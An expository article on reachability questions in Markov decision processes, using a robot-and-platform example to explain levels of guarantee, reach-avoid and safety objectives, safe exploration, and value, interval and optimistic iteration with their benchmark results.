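# Reachability in Markov decision processes and its undecidability for infinite-state systems

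## What is the difference between a trajectory reaching a set and a policy guaranteeing it?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a partly random world. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. Engineers use MDPs to plan the movements of robots and spacecraft, and computer scientists use them to check randomised programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act by trial and error, usually model the problem as an MDP.

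The reachability question for an MDP is whether the agent can get into a given set of states, or stay inside one. An example is whether a spacecraft can dock, and whether it can keep clear of the station's hull until it does. Algorithms can answer such questions when there are finitely many states. Many systems have infinitely many, such as a program with an unbounded counter, a queue with no length limit, or a robot whose position is a real number. Reachability is undecidable for infinite-state systems in general, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

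The claim that an agent "can get into" a set has several possible meanings. It might mean that some possible run ends in the set. It might also mean that the agent has a policy that brings it there whatever happens, or with probability at least 0.9, or that for any probability below 1, it has a policy that reaches the set with at least that probability. The same agent can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

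### States, trajectories and policies

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of available actions for each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Unless stated otherwise, the states are countable, meaning one can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, possibly without end.

Take a robot that stands at a spot $s$ below a platform. It has three actions there.

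- Ramp: with probability 0.9 the robot arrives on the platform, and with probability 0.1 it slides off into a pit that it cannot leave.
- Stairs: with probability 0.5 it arrives on the platform, and with probability 0.5 it slips back to $s$.
- Wait: it stays at $s$.

Once it reaches the platform, it stays there. The platform is the only state in the goal set, which is the set of states to reach.

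A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. One trajectory begins $s$, stairs, $s$, stairs, platform. Another alternates between $s$ and stairs forever.

A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. "Always take the stairs" needs only the current state, but "take the stairs twice, then the ramp" needs the history, because the robot is at $s$ before each attempt and its next action depends on how many attempts it has made. Many authors also let a policy randomize its choices. This changes little below, except that those choices then count among the random events.

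Once the start state and policy are fixed, only chance determines the trajectory. Katoen (2011), in *Reachability Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the result as a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) whose states are whole histories, so even a finite MDP becomes an infinite chain. The probability of any finite beginning of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, use a standard theorem of measure theory to extend these probabilities in exactly one way to sets of infinite trajectories. The policy's probability of reaching the goal is the probability of the set of trajectories that reach it.

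For the policy that always takes the ramp, this probability is 0.9. For the policy that always takes the stairs, the robot arrives at the first attempt with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4, and so on:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1.$$

The model still contains the endless trajectory $s, s, s, \dots$, because each of its steps is possible. But its first $n$ steps have probability $2^{-n}$, so the whole trajectory has probability at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and therefore probability 0.

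The value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the goal set that policies can attain or approach from there, in symbols

$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\sup_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach } G),$$

where $\pi$ runs over policies and $G$ is the goal set. The supremum (least upper bound) is there for a reason. Consider the policies "try the stairs $n$ times, then take the ramp". Each reaches the platform with probability $1-0.1\cdot 2^{-n}$: 0.9, 0.95, 0.975, and so on. They approach 1 and none of them attains it. In this example the policy that never gives up on the stairs does attain it, so the value at $s$ is 1 either way. Kiefer and colleagues point out that an infinite-state MDP may have no policy that attains the value. In the pit the value is 0, and if someone closed the stairs the value at $s$ would fall to 0.9.

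### Two meanings of "safe set"

Spacecraft docking shows why the phrase "safe set" is confusing. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) train a controller for a chaser satellite that must dock with a target satellite. Their goal set contains the states in which position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate are all within docking tolerance. Their failure set is the target's body plus a buffer. The chaser has to pass close to the failure set to reach the goal set because the docking port is on the target.

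A "safe set" can mean a set of states the system should reach, such as the docked states of a craft that is no longer at risk once it docks. It can also mean a set the system should never leave, such as all the states outside the failure set. A rendezvous problem in *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (2018) involves both: one craft must dock with another while staying inside a cone where its sensors can observe the other craft accurately, and the required probability of success is 0.8.

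Papers use conflicting notation for safety. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) write Safe(T) for the trajectories that always stay in T, whereas Kiefer and colleagues write Safety(T) for the trajectories that never enter T. A safety theorem carried from one paper to the other therefore needs T replaced by its complement.

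Getting in and staying in have a simple relation to each other. Let $S$ be a set of states. A trajectory fails to stay in $S$ exactly when, at some step, its state lies outside $S$, and that is what it means to reach the states outside $S$. So

$$\text{never leave } S \;=\; \text{never reach the states outside } S.$$

The two sides are one event. For any fixed policy it follows that

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{never leave } S) = 1-\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach the outside of } S).$$

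For the robot, let $S$ consist of the spot $s$ and the platform. Staying in $S$ then means never falling into the pit. The ramp policy stays in $S$ with probability 0.9, and the stairs policy does so with probability 1. The policy that waits forever also stays in $S$ with probability 1, but it never reaches the platform.

By the same equation, the highest probability of staying in $S$, over all policies, is 1 minus the *lowest* probability of reaching a state outside $S$. As Katoen observes, if the *highest* probability of reaching such a state is at most some small $\varepsilon$, then the system stays in $S$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under every policy, not only the best one.

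Most practical tasks combine the two requirements, and the combination has the name reach-avoid: reach the goal set, and enter no unsafe state before that. With goal set $G$ and unsafe set $B$, a trajectory with states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ succeeds when

$$\exists k:\ s_k\in G \ \text{ and }\ s_j\notin B \text{ for all } j\le k.$$

This definition does not constrain the trajectory after it arrives. *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (2019) uses the same condition with a deadline, so the system must hit the target at some step up to $N$ and lie in the safe set at every earlier step. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) study the continuous-time version and define the set of start states from which some control succeeds with probability greater than a threshold $p$. They also treat staying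 inside a set as a case of this problem, where the set itself is the target, everything outside it is the avoid set, and arrival counts only at the final moment.

The pit in the robot example has no exit, so any trajectory that reaches the platform has avoided the pit, and reach-avoid is the same as plain reaching. If a ladder led from the pit back to $s$, the policy that always takes the ramp would reach the platform with probability 1, since a fall would only delay it. The probability of arriving without falling would still be 0.9. A method that handles only plain reaching can recover the reach-avoid answer if we first remove every exit from the unsafe states, which here means removing the ladder. Hoshino and Nakahira do this when they make both the target set and the avoid set absorbing. This works in general, so reach-avoid is no harder to decide than reachability as long as one can recognise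 the unsafe states.

Deadlines change which policy is best. With one step left, the ramp is better because it succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the stairs. With two steps left, the robot does best by trying the stairs first and taking the ramp if it slips, which gives a success probability of 0.95. With no deadline, it should never take the ramp. Arrival within $k$ steps is called bounded reachability, as in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026). From here on, reaching has no deadline unless one is stated, and the undecidability results depend on there being no deadline.

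### How strong a guarantee?

Let $\pi$ be a policy and $\tau$ a trajectory, where $\tau$ follows $\pi$ if $\pi$ can produce it. The levels of guarantee then differ only in their quantifiers. The last column gives the answer for the robot at $s$, where it can take the ramp, take the stairs or wait.

| Level | Condition | Robot at $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | $\exists\pi\ \exists\tau$ following $\pi$: $\tau$ reaches $G$ | yes |
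| At least $p$ | $\exists\pi$: $\Pr^{\pi}(\text{reach } G)\ge p$ | yes, for every $p$ |
| Limit-sure | $\forall\varepsilon>0\ \exists\pi$: $\Pr^{\pi}(\text{reach } G)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ | yes |
| Almost-sure | $\exists\pi$: $\Pr^{\pi}(\text{reach } G)=1$ | yes, by the stairs |
| Sure | $\exists\pi\ \forall\tau$ following $\pi$: $\tau$ reaches $G$ | no |
| At least $p$ under every policy | $\forall\pi$: $\Pr^{\pi}(\text{reach } G)\ge p$ | only for $p=0$ |

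Sure implies almost-sure, which implies limit-sure, which implies "at least $p$" for every $p$ below 1, and any positive $p$ implies possible.

Some policy reaches the goal set $G$ with probability above 0 exactly when some trajectory reaches $G$. This is because a trajectory that reaches $G$ does so after finitely many steps, and the product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive. Possible reachability therefore depends only on the graph of possible transitions, not on the sizes of their probabilities. Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues (2015) observe in *Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* that the same holds for MDPs whose states include unbounded counters, where reaching a target with positive probability is the same problem as reaching it in the underlying system without probabilities.

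With only the ramp and waiting available, reaching the platform is possible, and a policy can achieve it with probability at least $p$ for every $p$ up to 0.9, but it is not limit-sure. Some trajectory succeeds, yet no policy guarantees success. Adding the stairs makes reachability almost-sure but not sure, and no mixture of the three actions makes it sure. Every action at $s$ has a possible outcome that falls short of the platform: the ramp may end in the pit, the stairs may lead back to $s$, and waiting always leads back to $s$. Every policy therefore allows a trajectory that never reaches the platform. Reachability would become sure only with a new action, such as a lift that always delivers the robot to the platform.

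How much the difference between almost-sure and sure reachability matters depends on how far one trusts the probabilities. If the 0.5 chance of slipping on the stairs is right, forty slips in a row have a probability below one in a trillion, and the endless trajectory is no practical concern. If ice makes the stairs impassable and the model doesn't account for it, the almost-sure guarantee fails, while the lift still works. Abdulla and colleagues note that sure reachability ignores probabilities, so one can read it as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcome of every random event.

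Almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees differ in the order of their quantifiers. An almost-sure guarantee requires a single policy that works for every error $\varepsilon$ ($\exists\pi\ \forall\varepsilon>0$), while a limit-sure guarantee lets the policy depend on the error one is willing to accept ($\forall\varepsilon>0\ \exists\pi$). Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to separate the levels. In both games, the player faces one of several possible MDPs without knowing which.

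In one game, a standard deck of 52 is missing one card. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and may guess the missing card once, at any time. A player who waits until 51 different cards have turned up and then names the other one wins with probability 1. The win is not sure, because one of the 51 remaining cards might never turn up.

In the other game, someone has added a duplicate of one card, and the player must name it. If the player samples for a long time and then names the most frequent card, they win with probability close to 1, and longer sampling brings that probability closer to 1. But whenever the player stops, a wrong card may happen to be the most frequent, so the game is limit-sure but not almost-sure. This gap does not occur in a single MDP with finitely many states that are all visible to the agent, but it can occur when there are infinitely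 many states.

Some policy reaches the set with probability greater than $p$ exactly when the value is greater than $p$. This equivalence can fail if "greater than" is replaced by "at least", because the value may equal $p$ without any policy attaining it.

The bottom row of the table, "under every policy", matters when nobody gets to choose the policy. In the robot example somebody does, so "there exists a policy" is the natural quantifier. Katoen gives randomised distributed algorithms as a typical use of MDPs, where the choices stand for the order in which concurrent processes take their steps. The designer has no control over that order, so a useful guarantee has to hold for all policies. The robot has no such guarantee of reaching the platform, because it might wait forever. But it can take the ramp at most once, so under every policy it falls into the pit with probability at most 0.1.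 If waiting were not allowed, it would reach the platform with probability at least 0.9 under every policy.

### When no policy guarantees reaching

A trajectory either reaches $G$ or stays outside $G$ forever. Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, state this as a partition of the set of all trajectories. It is tempting to lift the statement to policies and to conclude that if no policy guarantees reaching $G$, some policy must guarantee staying away. That is a mistake. To negate "there exists a policy" one has to write "for every policy":

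$$\neg\,\exists\pi:\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach } G)=1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \forall\pi:\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach } G)<1.$$

In words, every policy has some chance of missing the set. Whether some policy guarantees avoiding the set is an independent question, as the robot example shows. With all three actions available, one policy guarantees reaching the platform (taking the stairs) and another guarantees avoiding it (waiting). With only the ramp, neither guarantee exists, because the only policy reaches the platform with probability 0.9 and misses it with probability 0.1.

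If an MDP has finitely many states and every policy from a fixed start state risks missing the target set, that risk cannot be arbitrarily small. Doyen and van den Bogaard prove that every policy then misses with probability at least $\alpha^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of states and $\alpha$ is the smallest positive probability in the MDP. For the robot with the ramp alone, this gives a crude lower bound of $0.1^3=0.001$, compared with the true value of 0.1.

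The same care applies to claims about staying inside a set. Suppose a tester watches the robot take the ramp and fall into the pit. That one trajectory refutes the claim that the robot avoids the pit for certain under every policy, and it shows that the policy the robot was following is unsafe. It does not refute the claim that some policy avoids the pit for certain, which is true in this example. Refuting that claim would require showing that every policy risks the pit.

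### Why staying inside a set is different

Almost-sure and sure guarantees differ for reaching the platform, but they are always equivalent for staying inside a set if the states are countable. Chatterjee and colleagues briefly explain why.

If a policy keeps the system inside $S$ with probability 1, it does so surely, meaning that no trajectory following the policy leaves $S$. Suppose one did, at step $k$. Its first $k$ steps each have positive probability, so a trajectory starts with these steps with some positive probability $q$. Every trajectory that starts this way leaves $S$, so the system leaves $S$ with probability at least $q$, which contradicts the assumption.

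The argument does not carry over to reaching a goal. Leaving a set happens at a definite step and is final, but a trajectory can fail to reach a goal without failing at any particular step. The robot can slip on the stairs a hundred times and still reach the platform later. Every finite prefix of $s, s, s, \dots$ has positive probability, but each also has continuations that reach the platform, so none of that probability counts as failure.

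The proof also requires countably many states. If a robot's next position is a uniformly random real number between 0 and 1, and 1/2 is the only forbidden point, the robot lands on 1/2 with probability 0. It therefore stays safe almost surely, even though 1/2 is a possible position. The proof fails here because it multiplies positive probabilities, and each individual position has probability 0.

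Whether a policy can keep the system inside $S$ with certainty therefore depends only on which transitions are possible. If the ramp's risk fell from 0.1 to one in a billion, a robot that must stay out of the pit for certain would still have to avoid the ramp. Transition probabilities do matter if the policy only has to keep the system inside $S$ with probability 0.999 instead of 1.

In a finite MDP, limit-sure safety (staying inside a set) also coincides with the other two levels, as Doyen and van den Bogaard note. In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) find that limit-sure and almost-sure safety still coincide in finite games where a team faces an opponent and its members have no shared source of randomness. For reaching a set, the two levels can differ in these games. In their example, two robots try to get one of them past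 a guarded door, but they wreck each other if both go at once. If each goes with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, the team succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces the risk of a collision but can't eliminate it.

### Getting back: safe exploration

A robot that learns by trial and error has to visit states it does not know. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows that marking the dangerous states and avoiding them is not enough, since a state can be harmless in itself and still leave the robot with no policy for getting back.

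The paper starts with ergodicity, an assumption in most exploration methods of the time that from any state, some policy reaches any other state. Under ergodicity, every mistake is reversible. A crashed helicopter is an obvious counterexample. A less obvious one is an undamaged rover at the bottom of a crater whose slopes are too steep to climb. In the table's terms, the crater floor fails a reachability test whose goal set is home.

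Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by that test. The robot explores with an outbound policy until some recall time $T$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy can bring the robot home from wherever it is at time $T$ with overall probability at least $\delta$. Demanding $\delta=1$ is usually too strict, since enough bad luck can break almost any physical system.

Safety in this sense is a property of policies, and no list of permitted states can replace it. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small MDP in which two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other ends in a trap with probability 1. Forbidding the shared state would rule out the safe policy, and permitting it would allow the unsafe one. Safety depends on how often a policy takes a risk. If a bridge drops the robot with probability 0.1 at each crossing,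 one round trip leaves it at home with probability 0.81, which meets a requirement of 0.8. A second round trip over the same bridge lowers the probability to about 0.66.

Another of their examples also depends on the order of quantifiers. The robot does not know which of two worlds it is in and considers them equally likely. The way home leads through a different door in each world. A return policy exists for each world, but this is weaker than having a single policy that works in both, and no such policy exists. The robot has to commit to one policy without knowing which world it is in, so it was unsafe to set out.

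They tested the idea on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could move between squares 20 metres wide if the slope was no steeper than 45 degrees down or 5 degrees up, so it could descend many slopes that it could not climb. With the ordinary exploration method, it soon got stuck in a crater. With a return requirement of 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by entropy reduction (7,680 against 3,214). With a requirement of 0.70, it learned about eleven times as much as with the ordinary method. The return requirement increased learning here because a stuck rover cannot gather new information. The terrain made a requirement of 1 impossible to meet.

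A later experiment on Martian terrain, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), tested avoiding unsafe steps and being able to return as separate requirements. A rover that avoided unsafe steps but didn't check for a way back quickly reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked for a way back but assumed every state was reachable explored unsafely. The method that checked both requirements covered over 80% of the safely reachable area. A robot needs to stay within the states that are harmless and from which a safe way home exists, and the second condition is itself a reachability question about policies.

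### What it means to decide such a question

Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists, given the robot's beliefs about the world. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Undecidability is a much stronger barrier, and explaining it takes a few definitions.

A decision problem is a class of yes-or-no questions, each with a finite description. For example, given an MDP, a start state and a goal set, does some policy reach the goal set with probability 1? If the MDP has infinitely many states, the description cannot list them, so it must give rules that generate them, such as a short program with counters. Each level in the table gives a separate decision problem.

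An algorithm decides the problem if it halts with the right answer for every question in the class. The problem is undecidable if no algorithm does this. Abdulla and colleagues prove, for instance, that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure reachability are all undecidable for a class of MDPs with two unbounded counters. Undecidability is a property of the whole class. Each question in the class still has a definite answer, and someone may well find a proof of it by studying the particular system.

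A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever on a no. Possible reachability is semi-decidable whenever the rules let a computer list the next states one by one. The computer examines longer and longer initial segments of trajectories until one reaches the goal set. If none does and there are infinitely many states, the search may run forever, and an observer cannot tell at any point whether the goal is unreachable or just not yet found. This search does not work in general for a policy that guarantees arrival, because a policy must specify what to do after each of infinitely many histories, while a successful trajectory is finite and can be written down and checked.

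## How is reachability decided when there are finitely many states?

With finitely many states, algorithms can decide every level of guarantee. Almost-sure reachability then depends only on which transitions can happen, as do possible reachability, sure reachability and staying inside a set with certainty, so an algorithm can decide all four by searching the transition graph. It has to calculate with probabilities only when the question is about a probability strictly between 0 and 1, such as whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95.

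### Answers from the graph alone

For possible reachability, the search works backwards from the goal states. Each round adds every state that has an action with *at least one* possible outcome in the collection so far. In the robot example, the collection starts with just the platform. The search adds the spot $s$ because the ramp can lead to the platform, but never adds the pit because it leads only to itself. Every round except the last adds a state, so with $n$ states the search ends within $n$ rounds. The states left out have value 0.

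To decide sure reachability, we add a state to the collection only if it has an action whose possible outcomes are *all* already in the collection. The final collection is called the attractor of the goal set. The robot's attractor contains only the platform, since no action at $s$ is certain to lead there. With the lift added, $s$ would join in the first round. A state that joins in round $k$ has an action whose outcomes all joined earlier, so the robot can reach the goal from it within $k$ steps whatever happens. At a state that never joins, every action has an outcome that also never joins, so the robot may never reach the goal, whichever actions it chooses.

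To find the states from which a policy can stay inside a safe set, the algorithm starts with the whole set and deletes each state in which every action might lead outside the current set. Deleting one state can leave another without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. Suppose the safe set consists of $s$ and the platform. If all three actions are available, the algorithm deletes nothing, because the robot can wait or take the stairs. If only the ramp is available, it deletes $s$. If the safe set also contained a corridor that led only to $s$, the algorithm would delete the corridor in the next round, even though the robot can't fall into the pit directly from there. Each remaining state has an action that keeps the robot within the remaining states, and a policy that picks those actions is safe. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent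 Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) uses the same deletion for two-player games, where it also takes at most as many rounds as there are states.

Almost-sure reachability combines searching with deleting, because the robot has to make progress without ever risking a state from which the goal is lost:

1. Delete every state from which no trajectory reaches the goal.
2. Forbid every action that might lead to a deleted state.
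3. Repeat with the remaining states and actions until nothing changes.

In the full example, the first round deletes the pit and forbids the ramp. The robot can still reach the platform by the stairs, so $s$ remains and reachability is almost-sure. If the robot can only take the ramp or wait, the first round again deletes the pit and forbids the ramp. Waiting never gets the robot to the platform, so the second round deletes $s$.

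The robot can reach the goal with probability 1 from every survivor. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest positive probability in the MDP. Each survivor has a path to the goal of at most $n$ permitted steps, so a robot that always takes a permitted action that may bring it closer arrives within $n$ steps with probability at least $\alpha^n$. If it fails, it is still at a survivor and can try again. After $k$ tries, the probability that it has not arrived is at most $(1-\alpha^n)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. The argument needs finitely many states because, with infinitely many, the chance of success may have no positive lower bound that holds at every state.

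Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that such searches are often much faster than numerical computation. Many tools therefore run the searches first and compute probabilities only for the states that remain. In one of the two tools they tested, however, the extra searches consistently slowed down some benchmarks.

### The value equation

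Write $P(t\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $t$. The value satisfies

$$V(s)=1 \ \text{ for } s\in G,\qquad V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{t}P(t\mid s,a)\,V(t)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In words, the value of a state is the expected value of the next state under the best action. The equation can have other solutions too. For the pit it reads $V(\text{pit})=V(\text{pit})$, which is true of any number. Suppose we set the pit's value to 0 by hand and let the robot choose only between the ramp and waiting. Then the equation at $s$ is

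$$V(s)=\max\{0.9,\ V(s)\},$$

and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. The true value is 0.9. The solution $V(s)=1$ is circular: waiting is worth 1 because it leads back to $s$, and $s$ is worth 1 because the robot can wait there.

The value is the least non-negative solution. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. Then $V_0$ is 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere, and putting $V_k$ into the right-hand side of the equation gives $V_{k+1}$. These numbers rise towards the value, because a trajectory that reaches the goal does so after finitely many steps. Any non-negative solution $x$ is at least as large as $V_0$ in every state. Larger numbers on the right-hand side never give a smaller result, so $x$ is also at least as large as $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on, and therefore at least as large as the value. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov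 Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) uses the same characterisation for continuous states.

Katoen sets $V$ to 0 wherever the goal is unreachable and states that the solution is then unique. This works for the pit, but the wait action is a counterexample to uniqueness. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) includes the missing condition: under every policy, the system must eventually reach the goal set or a state of value 0 with probability 1. The robot violates this condition if it can wait forever.

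### Linear programming and memoryless policies

The argument for the least solution works just as well for inequalities. If $x$ is non-negative, equals 1 on the goal and satisfies

$$x_s \ \ge\ \sum_t P(t\mid s,a)\,x_t \quad\text{for every state } s\notin G \text{ and every action } a,$$

then $x$ is nowhere below the value. The value itself satisfies these inequalities, so one finds it by minimising $\sum_s x_s$ subject to them. This is a linear program, meaning that both the constraints and the quantity to minimise are linear. For the robot it is

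$$\text{minimise } x_s+x_{\text{pit}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_s\ge 0.9+0.1\,x_{\text{pit}},\quad x_s\ge 0.5+0.5\,x_s,\quad x_s\ge x_s,$$

with one constraint each for the ramp, the stairs and waiting. The constraint for the stairs simplifies to $x_s\ge1$, so the solution is $x_s=1$ and $x_{\text{pit}}=0$. Without the stairs it is $x_s=0.9$.

The program has one variable per state and one constraint per available action in each state, so it is about as large as the MDP. Known algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. As Katoen concludes, one can therefore decide in polynomial time whether the value exceeds a given fraction $p$. A guarantee under every policy requires the lowest probability of reaching the goal. To compute it, one uses a graph search to find the states where this probability is 0,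 fixes their values at 0, and then solves a similar program with the inequalities reversed. The input size can still be a problem in practice, since a system with thirty on-off switches has more than a billion states.

A memoryless deterministic policy assigns one fixed action to each state. In a finite MDP, one such policy attains the value from every start state. Roughly, this is because the best way to continue from $s$ is the same on the third visit as on the first, provided there is no deadline. Katoen's recipe, which picks any action that attains the maximum in the equation, can fail. In the full example, $s$ has value 1 and waiting attains the maximum because it leads to a state of value 1, but a robot that always waits never arrives. The policy has to pick a maximising action that may bring the robot closer to the goal.

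Such an action always exists where the value is positive. If the maximising actions never led to the goal from some group of states with positive value, one could slightly lower the numbers of the highest-valued states in the group without violating any of the inequalities. The value would then not be the least solution.

A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so one of them attains the supremum in the definition of the value. If the value is 1, that policy reaches the target with probability 1, so limit-sure and almost-sure reachability coincide in finite MDPs.

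Policy iteration searches these policies directly. It computes the success probabilities of the current policy, switches to better actions where there are any, and repeats. Suppose the robot starts with "always wait", which succeeds with probability 0. With $s$ worth 0, the ramp scores 0.9 and the stairs 0.5, so the method switches to the ramp. With $s$ now worth 0.9, the stairs score $0.5+0.5\cdot0.9=0.95$, so it switches to the stairs. "Always take the stairs" succeeds with probability 1, and no action improves on it. The method always terminates, but it may take exponentially many rounds.

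### Value iteration and its stopping error

Value iteration computes $V_0,V_1,V_2,\dots$ one after another. It is the method of choice in most modern tools, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which is about the harder case of learning unknown probabilities. On the full example the first rounds at $s$ are

$$V_1=\max\{0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0\}=0.9,\qquad V_2=\max\{0.9,\ 0.5+0.5\cdot0.9,\ 0.9\}=0.95,\qquad V_3=0.975.$$

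The distance to the true value of 1 halves with each round and never becomes 0, so the computation has to stop before reaching 1. For years the usual rule was to stop when no state's number changed by more than a small tolerance from one round to the next.

A small change is no evidence of accuracy, because the iteration may simply be slow. Take a state with a single action. With probability 0.999 the system stays put, with probability 0.0005 it moves to the goal, and with probability 0.0005 it falls into a pit. By symmetry the value is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001 the computation stops right there and reports 0.0005. In general

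$$V_k=\tfrac12\,(1-0.999^k),$$

and the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. It takes 6,212 rounds to get within 0.001 of the true value. A smaller tolerance would help in this case, but for any tolerance there is a slower system that defeats it.

Model checkers, programs engineers use to verify such systems, made this error in practice. Quatmann and Katoen ran two of the best known, PRISM and Storm, on a small MDP whose value is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, no valid stopping rule for reachability was known until the 2010s.

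 Until then, as that 2023 paper puts it, every implementation resorted to a best-effort rule without any actual guarantee.

### End components and interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege proposed solving this with interval iteration, which approaches the value from above as well as from below. Alongside the rising numbers, the computer keeps a second set that starts at 1 everywhere except in the states known to have value 0, and it applies the same update to both sets. The true value always lies between the two, so the computation can stop once they are close. For the slow system, the first round gives the interval from 0.0005 to 0.9995, which shows that the value is still almost entirely unknown.

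The upper numbers may not decrease to the true value. When the choices at $s$ are the ramp and waiting, the lower number at $s$ is 0.9 after one round, while the upper number is $\max\{0.9,\,1\}=1$ in every round. The interval never closes because the upper sequence stays at the circular solution.

The cause is an end component, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and get from any state to any other with probability 1. The spot $s$ with the wait action is one. The stairs don't belong to it because they may take the robot out. All states in an end component have the same value, since a policy can move between them freely. A policy that stays forever in an end component with no goal state never reaches the goal.

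Interval iteration therefore begins by collapsing each such component into a single state that keeps only the actions that may lead out. In the example this removes waiting, and the upper number drops to 0.9 in the first round. Suppose the robot could also walk to and from a second spot, where the ramp succeeds with probability 0.6. Any shared value from 0.9 to 1 would then satisfy the equation. Collapsing merges the two spots into one state with two ramps, and the better ramp gives 0.9. A component with no exit and no goal state, such as the pit, gets the value 0.

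After the collapse every policy ends in the goal or in a state of value 0 with probability 1, so the equation has only one solution and both sequences converge to it. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove a bound on how long this takes. Let $\eta<1$ be the smallest positive transition probability, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which the system can end, under any policy, with positive probability. The gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after

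$$I\cdot\left\lceil \log_{\,1-\eta^{I}}\varepsilon\right\rceil$$

rounds. For the slow system $\eta=0.0005$ and $I=1$, so the bound for a gap of 0.002 is 12,427 rounds, about twice the 6,212 it really takes. Since $I$ can grow with the number of states and $\eta^I$ shrinks exponentially in $I$, the worst case is exponential. On the MDP where PRISM and Storm had gone wrong, interval iteration gave a correct answer after roughly 300,000 rounds.

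### Faster methods and remaining errors

Two later methods get reliable bounds with less work. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration tracks two probabilities: that of having reached the goal within $k$ steps, and that of still being undecided. For the slow system these are 0.0005 and 0.999 after one step. Of the 0.001 that has been decided, half went to the goal. The undecided part faces the same odds again, so the value is

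$$0.0005+0.999\cdot\frac{0.0005}{0.001}=0.5,$$

which is exact after a single round. With several undecided states the odds differ from state to state, and the smallest and largest ratios give a lower and an upper bound.

Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then tests the guess with the inequality from the linear program. For the slow system, a guess of 0.51 passes because one more round lowers it to 0.50999, while a guess of 0.49 fails because one more round raises it.

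Hartmanns and colleagues compared the main methods on 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The results below are for Storm, which Volk, Heck and colleagues present in the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026). Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear programs, used here without the optional speed-ups.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
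| Ordinary value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |

Linear programming is the only one of these methods that runs in polynomial time in the worst case, but it solved the fewest problems. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend ordinary or optimistic value iteration as a sensible default. They also found that policy iteration and linear programming clearly did better on a set of 200 numerically difficult problems from runtime monitoring.

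An exact method can still give wrong answers on a computer that rounds its numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues built an MDP with two chains of $n$ states, one leading to the goal and one to a trap. In each state, the agent can move along its chain, with a probability of 1/2 of falling back to the start, or jump to the goal or the trap with equal probability. The best policy moves along the chain in almost every state and succeeds with probability 2/3. But the chance of getting through a whole chain without falling back is about $2^{-n}$, which soon drops below the solvers' precision. Policy iteration was correct only up to $n=20$, and the nine linear-programming solvers that round were correct only up to limits between $n=18$ and $n=34$. Past those limits, they returned about 1/2. Computing with exact fractions gave the right answer but took longer.

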